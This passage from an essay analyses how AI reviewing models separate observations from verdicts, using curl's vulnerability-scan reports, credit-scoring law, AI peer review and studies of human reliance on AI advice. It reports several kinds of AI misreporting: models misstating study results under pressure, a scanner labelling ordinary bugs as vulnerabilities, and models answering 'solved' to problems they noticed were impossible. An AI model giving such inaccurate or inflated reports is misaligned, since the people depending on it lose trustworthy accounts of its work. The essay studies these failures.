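Rewording the correctness question also lowered the score for the models' stated verdicts, by an average of 0.127 across four reworded versions. The score for the isolated judgment fell by only 0.024. When a model contradicted itself between the ordinary question and the negated one, the isolated judgment nearly always matched its answer to the ordinary question.

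A model that calls a function "correct" in reply to one question and "incorrect" in reply to another may have a stable assessment that it expresses badly. A developer can reduce the problem by asking the question in its plain, positive form. Jang and colleagues tested only two-way judgments by models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and larger models writing long reviews may behave differently. Their method also recovered judgments, such as "safe", so it can't show whether a model can describe a pattern without judging it.

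### Changes of fact and changes of tone

A report can be slanted by stating something false or by describing a true result in loaded language. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, measured the two separately. They gave a model summaries of four invented studies and asked it to explain the results:

- a real effect;
- an apparent effect that length differences between the responses could explain;
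- a large study that found no effect;
- a study with the same outcome that was too small to settle the question.

The experiment used four prompts: one for a neutral reading, one for an honest reading, one for a "brutally critical" reading, and one for the strongest possible case that the results were meaningful. Each combination ran 30 times, for a total of 480 reports. Another model compared every report with the correct interpretation and marked changes of fact and changes of tone.

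The table shows the share of reports that misstated the result.

| Study | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Looking for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Effect explained by length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Large study, no effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Small study, no clear effect | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Under the critical prompt, the model rejected the real effect, citing doubts about the sample size or how uniform the results were. This was partly because the prompt told it to focus exclusively on weaknesses and give no benefit of the doubt. But a researcher who wanted a tough review would have reached a wrong conclusion.

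In its errors on the small study, the model reported no effect when it should have abstained. In the large study, the range of plausible values for one measured difference ran from −0.006 to 0.004, which leaves room only for a tiny effect. In the small study it ran from −0.171 to 0.024, almost 20 times as wide, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell whether there was an effect. When the prompt pushed the model to look for something meaningful, it mostly admitted that the study was small and declined to claim an effect, but presented the result as a clean finding of no effect.

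Tone was easier to shift than fact. The critical prompt changed the tone of 83% of reports on the effect explained by length and 100% of those on the other three studies. The prompt looking for significance changed the tone of 90% of reports on the large null study while leaving the facts correct every time. (The judging model also marked changes of tone in reports that it had marked as factually wrong, so these figures don't count only reports that kept their facts straight.)

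Balani and Panda don't name the model that wrote the reports, and a model did the grading, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The split between findings and verdicts is still useful for testing a reviewer, because a developer who checks only whether each finding is true would pass a report that calls a harmless null result "alarming".

### An output format with separate fields

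A reviewing model can put each part of its report in a separate field so that readers can see where it moves from observation to verdict. Suppose a company asks a model to review expense claims, and the model replies, "This employee is committing expense fraud." The table shows that reply rewritten in separate fields, with invented details.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | 14 of this employee's 60 claims last quarter were for between $48.00 and $49.99. |
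| Evidence | The 14 claim numbers, with dates and amounts. In the rest of the department, 6 of 300 claims fell in this range. The company requires receipts from $50 upward. |
| Confidence | 99% that the counts are right. 30% that the employee chose the amounts to avoid giving receipts. |
| Alternative explanations | A regular taxi fare or parking charge of about $49. A supplier with a fixed price. Advice from a manager to keep meals under $50. |
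| Question for a person | Should the company ask this employee for receipts? |

Anyone with access to the claims can check the observation by sorting a column. The evidence should include the comparison with the department, because 14 claims just under $50 would mean little if everyone there had a similar share.

The confidence field needs two numbers because it covers two claims. A single "high confidence" could make the accusation seem as certain as the counts, which are nearly certain. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) similarly advises developers of medical AI to keep the probability of a diagnosis separate from the risk of a bad outcome, and to prevent a label from silently becoming a recorded fact.

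Reporting only the most likely label can understate a patient's risk. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability that a growth is harmless, which would carry a 1% risk of serious illness, and a 40% probability that it is dangerous, which would carry a 30% risk. The patient's overall risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%. If the model reports only "harmless" and another program looks up the risk for harmless growths, the record will show 1%.

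Alternative explanations are most useful when they give the reader something to check. For example, if a taxi fare explains the claims, the same company should appear on all of them. A model could fill this field with explanations nobody would believe, so a developer who trains with this format should reward alternatives that turn out to be true or that a reader can quickly rule out.

Wording the last field as "How should the company respond to this fraud?" would also restore the verdict that the other fields left out. A good question is about a decision that somebody has the authority to make, and it can reasonably be answered either way.

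Separate fields also make training easier. DeepSeek's proof verifier lists issues separately from its score, so the researchers could check one against the other. A developer could likewise compare the observation with the data, test the confidence against later outcomes, and penalise any verdict outside the last field. But the observation field could still contain a judgment, as in "a suspicious 14 of 60 claims".

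### Words that already contain a judgment

A verdict can enter the observation field even if the model removes every adjective, because some nouns also imply one. Calling something a bug means claiming that the program does something it should not, which depends on what somebody wanted it to do. The adjective "toxic" both describes a comment and condemns it. The features in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment had the same problem, since people have to apply a standard of decency to decide whether a comment is obscene.

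Saying that something "violates rule 4" can also require judgment, though it sounds more factual. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' answers about whether someone had broken a rule depended on the rule's purpose as well as its text. The wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) and of the rating scale also affected the answers.

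A model can often replace a loaded word with what it observed and the standard it is applying. It could replace "there is a bug in the search function" with "the function returns −1 for an empty list but is documented as returning nothing". The programmer can then decide whether to change the code or the documentation. Similarly, "this comment is toxic" could become "the comment compares members of a religious group to insects, and section 3 of the forum's rules prohibits dehumanising language".

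The replacement still involves choices, such as mentioning the comparison with insects but not the comment's length. "Dehumanising" is itself a loaded word, although here it comes from the forum's rules. But the rewriting lets a reader who disagrees see whether she disputes the quotation, the rule or the way the model connected them. Replacing every loaded word would make reports tediously long. If a program crashes on ordinary input, "bug" is clear enough, and readers are unlikely to dispute it.

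### Whether reporting a finding requires a value judgment

A deeper objection to separating findings from verdicts is that scientists cannot avoid value judgments even when they stick to the facts, as Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

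If Rudner is right, a model reviewing code that reports "line 14 divides by a value that may be zero" has already weighed the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed fault. The workers who labelled photographs seem to have behaved much as he describes. They required more evidence when a mistake could hurt somebody, even though the photographs showed the same skirts and dogs.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning. A contest to predict how people's lives turn out produced low scores, which might suggest that life outcomes are hard to predict. If researchers wrongly draw that conclusion, governments may pass up useful policies, but if they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may rely on algorithms that harm the people they are meant to help. Researchers have to weigh those harms when deciding how much evidence either conclusion needs.

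Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted much of this reasoning but drew a different conclusion. He imagined a scientist who tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The physician should demand more certainty than the vet, so whatever standard the scientist uses to accept or reject the batch will be wrong for one of them. The scientist should therefore report the probability that the batch is safe and let each of them decide.

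A reviewing model is often in the scientist's position. If it reports a 30% chance that a function fails on an empty list, a team running a payroll system can delay its release, and a team building a temporary demo can go ahead. This is why the format has a number in the confidence field and a question in the last field.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that stating that the probability is 30% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 30%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, would be hard to carry out in practice, and does not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without attaching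 probabilities.

Part of this difficulty is easier to handle for a reviewing model, because a developer can collect many findings that the model rated 30% likely to be real and count how many were. If about 30% were, the number is useful to both teams, whatever theory of probability is correct. Values still affect how hard the model looks. Another hour of testing might move the 30% to 2% or 98%, and whether that hour is worthwhile depends on what the code controls.

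In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Review software often imposes a form too. If the confidence field accepts only "high", "medium" or "low" rather than a percentage, somebody has to decide whether 30% counts as low, and the answer will change what a reader does.

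A model that gives a percentage for each finding still has to choose which ones to list. It can suspect hundreds of faults in a large program, most with a probability near zero. A report that included them all would be useless, so the model needs a cut-off, and under the cost rule for raising findings, choosing one is a value judgment. Jeffrey allowed for this as well, since he thought a scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use. The payroll team and the demo team can each state their costs or set their own cut-off, so that the model applies a value judgment made by the people responsible for the code.

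## What happens when people treat a flag as a verdict?

The payroll team and the demo team can apply their own standards only if they know they have received a finding. People often receive a flag, meaning any finding that a tool raises for someone's attention, as a verdict. The message's heading may contain a judgment, or the recipients may act on the flag without checking it.

### Two scans of curl

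curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg leads the project. When its maintainers decide that a flaw is a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker could exploit it, they publish a warning in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which security teams around the world follow.

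In May 2026, Stenberg received a report from Mythos, the Anthropic model that Cloudflare also tried, on about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but "confirmed" meant only that the model had checked its own findings against the source code. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not label as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

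The second scan came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends model-written reports to open-source projects without human review. curl had asked to take part, and on 5 November the project received an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The model rated one of the 45 as medium severity and 44 as low, and it listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

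Four days later, the security company VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published so far, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. On 18 November, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gave results for all 45 reports. Most of the rejected reports described real bugs, so the number of rejections overstates how often the scanner was wrong.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
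|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Disputed verdict: the flaw exists, but curl does not consider it a vulnerability | 1 | 36 |
| False finding: the flaw does not exist | 3 | 4 |

The three findings from May that Stenberg calls false positives are a borderline case. They described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, so the observations may have been accurate. His label still seems reasonable, because a programmer who has read the documentation would expect that behaviour.

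In November, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, a precision of 91%, but precision was only 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The first figure measures the scanner's findings and the second its verdicts. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Of the 45 reports, 80% turned out to describe ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026.

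Part of that difference comes from curl, which has been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg explains why on daniel.haxx.se. AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, but often nobody would use that combination, or the fault would occur every time and a programmer would notice it immediately. Every CVE also makes security teams worldwide check and update their copies of curl. A model that sees only the code can't easily weigh these things, and even a model that knew about them would have no authority to set curl's standard.

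In one of the false findings, the model had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. An agent that applied the scanner's patches without checking them would have made curl less secure.

Other projects have had similar results. According to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the encryption library wolfSSL received 74 reports from the scanner. Only two were false, but only five had led to entries in the CVE catalogue.

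### What a wrong verdict costs

Labelling a real bug a vulnerability makes more work for curl's maintainers. They will want to fix the bug either way, but for a vulnerability they also have to agree on its severity, find out which versions it affects and write a public advisory. They were already so overloaded in the summer of 2026 that they refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Of the 41 real problems in the November batch, 11 were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was considering leaving the programme if later reports were equally trivial.

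The maintainers were receiving so many reports that they changed how they handle them shortly before the November batch arrived. Since 26 October 2026, anyone who thinks they have found a vulnerability of low or medium severity has had to post it publicly, and a maintainer labels it "ASSESS". After discussion, the label changes to "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM", and anyone who disagrees can argue for a different assessment. The maintainers therefore treat a scanner's report of a vulnerability as only a claim until a person has considered it.

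People can agree on the facts about a bug and still argue for months about the verdict, as they did in a dispute that began before either scan. A researcher had reported a bug in the way curl checks a website's certificate. To exploit it, an attacker needed a web address that starts with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow, and in most cases also needed a foothold on the victim's machine. curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to give it a CVE. The researcher appealed in February to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and MITRE sided with curl in June.

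Dismissing all of the scanner's verdicts would also be a mistake. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst vulnerabilities curl has had in a long time. A malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it, though only under conditions that would be very hard to meet. The report included a complete demonstration. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and released the next version of curl two weeks early.

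### What Anthropic counts as a true positive

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software, most of them through Project Glasswing. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, a "true positive rate" of 94.2%.

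This figure is much higher than curl's 11%, but the two measure different things. Anthropic's rate includes bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that a project is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the threats it guards against or are in code that users don't normally reach. The firms decide what counts, usually before the maintainers see the report. Anthropic's description of the firms' work also switches between "real bug" and "real vulnerability", a distinction that matters to curl's maintainers. If the firms had reviewed curl's 45 reports and counted every real bug, the rate would have been 91%, close to Anthropic's figure.

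The reviewed findings make up about 17% of the candidates. They are not a random sample either, because Anthropic prioritizes those of critical and high severity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a separate test of OSS Scanner, in which testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. The scanner rated none of its 45 curl findings high or critical, so these results are weak evidence of how many of those a maintainer should accept.

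VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises the 94.2% for another reason. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger. He finds it odd that the rate rose from 90.8% at the ledger's launch despite so many duplicates and withdrawals. VulnCheck sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how people see a competitor's claims, but anyone can check its counts against the ledger.

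A duplicate finding can still describe a real bug. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, whereas Garrity attributes the duplicates to other people finding and fixing the bugs first. Counting duplicates inflates the number of bugs found. Anthropic accepted this in November, when it stopped counting them and its total of reported findings fell.

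Withdrawals are harder to interpret. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if the bug was already known, or if an edit to the details requires a new entry. Only a retraction suggests a false finding, and the ledger's totals don't separate these reasons. Even if all 419 were false and the firms had wrongly confirmed every one, the rate would fall only to 5,590 out of 6,376, or 88%. Garrity's criticism therefore matters more for the number of bugs than for the share that are real.

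He also compares the 37,966 candidates with the only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. That comparison is unfair to the models, because Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 of its findings, and they can't fix bugs they don't know about. Anthropic counts 629 patches, about 12% of the findings it reported. The company considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than the true positive rate, although they take a long time to appear.

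A high true positive rate also does little to reduce maintainers' work. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reported findings directly to projects without the firms checking them, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. GitHub and Microsoft chose to filter findings first, much as Cloudflare does with its own code. According to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), their pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six projects.

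### When a score counts as a decision

curl's maintainers could overrule the scanner because they understood the code and checked every report. Somebody who applies for a loan has much less power over a credit score. The EU's highest court considered this problem in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to meet their payment commitments and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but called the details a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

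Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. If SCHUFA had only supplied information, the article would not apply to it. The German court hearing the case worried that OQ could not then get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

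The EU court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, keep or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If the score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one produce the score and another make the decision.

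The judgment complicates Jeffrey's advice to report a probability and let others decide. SCHUFA reported a probability, recommended nothing, and left the final decision to lenders. The court still treated the score as a decision because of how lenders used it. A developer therefore can't be sure that a model gives no verdicts just by reading its output, and also has to find out how often people depart from that output.

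A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking, since they may check every score and find that most are right. But a lender that can't check a score, for example because the calculation is secret, can do little more than accept or ignore it.

### The AI Act's exemption for detecting patterns

The EU's AI Act tries to identify risky systems in advance by their purpose. It imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. As adopted in 2024, Article 6(3) exempts a system in these fields if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

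A system can qualify by detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from those patterns, as long as it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's introduction gives the example of a system that checks a teacher's past grades for inconsistencies. After the teacher has graded the work, the system might point out that three essays received unusually low marks, and a person then decides whether to look at them again. A system can also qualify by performing only a preparatory task for an assessment.

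This exemption is narrow. The condition about patterns covers only patterns in people's decisions, and the person must have made the assessment first. A system that profiles people never qualifies, however its reports are worded. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as work performance, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring clearly fits that definition. A model that examines one employee's expense claims for signs of fraud probably does too, even if it reports only that 14 claims fell just under the limit for receipts.

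The exemption also depends on what the developer intends, while the SCHUFA judgment depends on what people do with the output. If a school buys the grading checker and starts changing every mark it flags without rereading the essay, the checker's stated purpose is the same, but it is now influencing grades without proper review. A developer who relies on the exemption would be wise to watch for this kind of use.

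Few companies need the exemption for now, because the duties it would spare them do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, postponed those duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Peer reviews without scores

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) kept verdicts out of the AI reviews it tried at its 2026 research conference. Before the trial, AAAI (2025) promised that the model would give no numerical ratings and that nobody would use its output to accept or reject papers automatically. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review listed strengths and weaknesses but contained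 no score or recommendation.

In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, by 0.67 points, but more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points. The most common complaint in written comments was that the reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. This complaint supports AAAI's decision to leave the verdict to people, since a score would have had to include those judgments.

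Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it did not. This could mean that people kept their own judgment, ignored the AI review, or already agreed with it. To tell whether withholding the score made a difference, AAAI would have needed to add scores to the AI reviews of some randomly chosen papers and compare the results.

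A review without a score can still imply a verdict. Two strengths and nine weaknesses read like a recommendation to reject. The instructions also required a detailed list of weaknesses in every review, so the model had no way to report that it had found none. Biswas and colleagues don't connect this rule to the complaints about nitpicking, but it would encourage a model to fill the list with minor points when a paper has no serious faults.

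### Findings with and without a recommendation

Benk and Miller (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people in the UK puzzles made of 16 words and asked whether each puzzle contained a given theme. People could wrongly accept an absent theme or miss a present one. Some got no help. Others got an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring the evidence and alternative interpretations. The last group got the tools without a recommendation. The AI's output was correct 70% of the time.

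All five groups were about equally accurate, but they differed in how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this with a quantity called the criterion,

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of absent themes the person wrongly accepts, and Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means that the person says yes more readily. The table shows how each group compared with people who had no help, whose average was about 1.16.

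| Help given | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring the evidence | −0.21 |
| Tools alone | −0.09 |

Someone moderately good at the puzzles, with a Z(H) − Z(F) of 1 and a c of 1.16, would accept about 25% of real themes and 5% of absent ones. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise those rates to about 37% and 9%. If accepting a theme meant accusing a suspect, as in the example Benk and Miller use to introduce the study, this person would accuse more of the guilty and almost twice as many of the innocent.

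Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because a test of accuracy alone would not detect it. People without help were very cautious and probably missed most of the themes, so a lower threshold could be an improvement wherever a miss does more harm than a false accusation. But nobody chose the new threshold. A security team that wants to change its standard of evidence would do better to discuss it openly than to let the layout of a report change it.

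The evidence that the recommendation caused the shift is weaker than it appears from the table. The fairest comparison is between the two groups that had the exploration tools, since only one of them also saw a recommendation. They differ by 0.12, about twice the standard error of 0.06 that Benk and Miller report for comparisons with the unaided group, so the evidence is suggestive but not decisive. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation differ from those who had only the tools by 0.25, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

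People with only the tools spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from absent ones but didn't affect their thresholds. Maintainers who can run a program to test a claim may be less suggestible than people solving word puzzles, so the experiment is worth repeating with real bug reports.

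Showing people a model's written reasoning may be more of a problem than showing them where to look. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring tasks with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Adding the model's written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. Tutors were less easily misled than the public when they saw only the model's label, but they still over-relied on it in about two thirds of cases.

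People also don't always look at the evidence they receive. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with the AI's advice 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they didn't. Participants chose when to use the evidence, so they may have done so mainly when they already doubted the advice. When they didn't use it, they most often relied on the AI's explanation, followed by its verdict.

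A long explanation can therefore persuade readers without giving them anything to test, and curl's maintainers found the scanner's reports excessively long. Maintainers can test a demonstration by running it. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose project also receives Anthropic's reports, told Help Net Security that a report with a working exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer". The exploit proves only that the bug exists, so the project still has to decide how serious it is.

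## What does a report of no findings show?

A maintainer can test a reported bug by running the attached exploit, but a report of no findings includes nothing to run. It is useful only if the model would probably have reported a problem if there had been one.

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 code changes, of which 100 contain a flaw. Its recall is 60%, so it flags 60 of the flawed changes and passes 40. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound changes, a false alarm rate of 5%, and passes the other 855. The programmer receives 895 null reports, 40 of them on flawed changes. A null report therefore lowers the chance that a change contains a flaw from 10% to 40/895, or about 4.5%.

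In general, the chance of a flaw after a null report is

base rate × (1 − recall) ÷ (base rate × (1 − recall) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

If the base rate stays at 10% and the false-alarm rate at 5%, the result depends heavily on recall.

| Recall | Chance of a flaw after a null report |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

At 5% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, the model flags flawed and sound changes equally often, so a null report gives the programmer no information about whether a change is flawed. The false alarm rate strongly affects whether she can trust a finding, but it has little effect on a null report. With 60% recall and flaws in 10% of changes, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% only raises the chance of a flaw after a null report from 4.5% to 5.3%. The base rate matters more. If half of the changes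 had flaws, that chance would be 30% even with the false alarm rate at 5%.

A developer who gives up recall for precision, as OpenAI did with its code reviewer, therefore makes each report of no findings less informative. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

Recall is also the figure developers are least likely to know, because measuring it properly requires a complete list of the flaws in the material. Developers usually use a list of known bugs instead, and these bugs are probably easier to find than the rest because someone has already found them.

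A model's recall on the remaining flaws also falls as people fix the ones it reports. Suppose a codebase has ten flaws and the model finds six, which the programmers fix. A second scan can find only the four that the model missed. Its recall on those four may be close to zero, even though its recall on the original ten was 60%.

### Repeating the check

An obvious response to imperfect recall is to run the review many times, as DeepSeek did when it checked its hardest proofs 64 times each. Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a run of clean results. If something has not happened in n independent trials, its chance of happening in the next trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 64 clean passes, the limit is 3/64, or just under 5%.

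If each pass has a chance p of finding something, the chance of 64 clean passes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁴. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.6%, so a clean run this long would be surprising if p were any higher.

The limit applies to the next pass by the same model with the same instructions, not to the chance that the proof contains an error. Repetition cannot expose an error that the model never detects, which is also true of DeepSeek's 16 reviews of each proof. Even an error that the model detects in 1% of passes would have a 53% chance of going undetected in all 64.

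If the model in the code-change example raises no false alarms and has a 60% chance of catching any given flaw each time it reads a change, the chance that the change has a flaw is 4.3% after one null report, 0.7% after three and 0.1% after five. If the model instead always catches 60% of flaws and never catches the other 40%, its recall in a test is the same, but the chance of a flaw stays at 4.3% even after 64 null reports.

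Real models presumably fall between these cases. A developer can estimate roughly where by planting flaws and checking whether recall keeps rising with more passes or levels off.

Requiring many clean passes also rejects a lot of sound work. If a model has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in each reading, independent of the others, a sound change has only about a 4% chance of passing 64 readings. The rule is practical only with a reviewer that very rarely raises false alarms or with a second check on its findings.

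A different kind of check, such as running the program, usually adds more than another reading by the same model. Using a different model may help less than expected. In NVIDIA's Olympiad system, a separate jury overestimated the system's proofs by the same amount as the system's own verifiers did.

### The empty scans of curl

In August 2026, curl's maintainers had some reason to think that vulnerabilities in curl were becoming scarce. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* wondered whether many vulnerability reports would arrive when the project began accepting them again after its month off, but just seven arrived in the first week, and only one described a real vulnerability.

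The AI tools had also stopped reporting findings. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes a post of 24 August in which Stenberg wrote that three CVEs were pending for the next release, that Anthropic's Mythos "can't find any more", and that OpenAI's Codex Security "shows an empty list". A third scanner, ZeroPath, had no findings either.

Fort works for AISLE, a security company that then ran its own system on the full codebase. On 25 August, Stenberg posted a new tally of Mythos 0, AISLE 29. curl 8.22.0 came out on 2 September with ten CVEs, and the maintainers credited Fort with six of them, all of low severity.

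The searches behind AISLE's claimed six-to-zero win were probably not equal. AISLE does not say which version of curl the empty scans covered, whether they covered all of the code or only recent changes, or how long they ran. The phrase "can't find any more" suggests that Mythos had scanned the code before, so the flaws it could find may already have been fixed. The empty list in Codex Security could mean that a fresh scan had found nothing, or that the maintainers had dealt with everything previously listed.

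AISLE also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells such scans and the article ends by offering one. The central fact doesn't depend on AISLE's account, because curl's own maintainers decide what gets a CVE, and Stenberg credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else. Some of the details are less reliable. According to AISLE, the maintainers assigned six CVEs within a few days and judged the other reports valid minor bugs, except for one false positive. But Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, described a long queue of reports, mostly from AISLE, that the team had stopped assessing before the release. The team already knew that some of the queued issues were real vulnerabilities, so six was an interim count. AISLE also includes all six among the 29 reports, although it dates three of them to 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg's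 tally.

AISLE's system would have given false reassurance too. curl had been using it since February, so its earlier runs had missed the six flaws unless programmers introduced them later. Its August run did not find all the remaining flaws either. In October, Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* announced 24 more fixed vulnerabilities. AISLE attributes 18 of them to a further audit it carried out at his request, though some may already have been waiting in the August queue.

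The high-severity flaw that Anthropic's OSS Scanner found is a more worrying example. Luna Tong reported it on 15 September, three weeks after Mythos had apparently stopped producing findings. The latest release at that point was from 2 September, so the flaw was very probably in the code when the scans found nothing.

The empty scans were evidence about what those tools could still find. But even before the scans, a program of curl's size almost certainly contained some undiscovered vulnerability. If the chance was 99%, a report of no findings from a model with 60% recall would lower it only to about 98%. For a large codebase, it is more useful to ask how many flaws of each kind a search would probably have caught than whether any flaw remains.

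Human audits of curl have also missed flaws. Stenberg counted 71 vulnerabilities that the project fixed in the six years after a 2016 audit, and 42 of them already existed in the version the auditors examined.

### Problems that a model notices and does not report

The scanners presumably did not report the flaws in curl because they had not found them. A model can also find a problem, mention it in passing and still return a clean result. Yang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It* with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible.

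In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. A gauge at that end shows the same lift in the valid version, but shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm in the impossible version. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million, which avoids the doubt about answer keys that affects many tests of false alarms.

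The 14 models received no warning that a problem might be impossible. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and a model rejected a problem by choosing "cannot solve" or withholding an answer. Answering "solved" to an impossible problem therefore amounts to reporting no findings about the problem statement. The valid versions serve as clean controls. The models also attempted 25 separate valid problems of the same types. Results for eight of them follow.

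| Model | Valid problems solved, of 25 | Impossible problems rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

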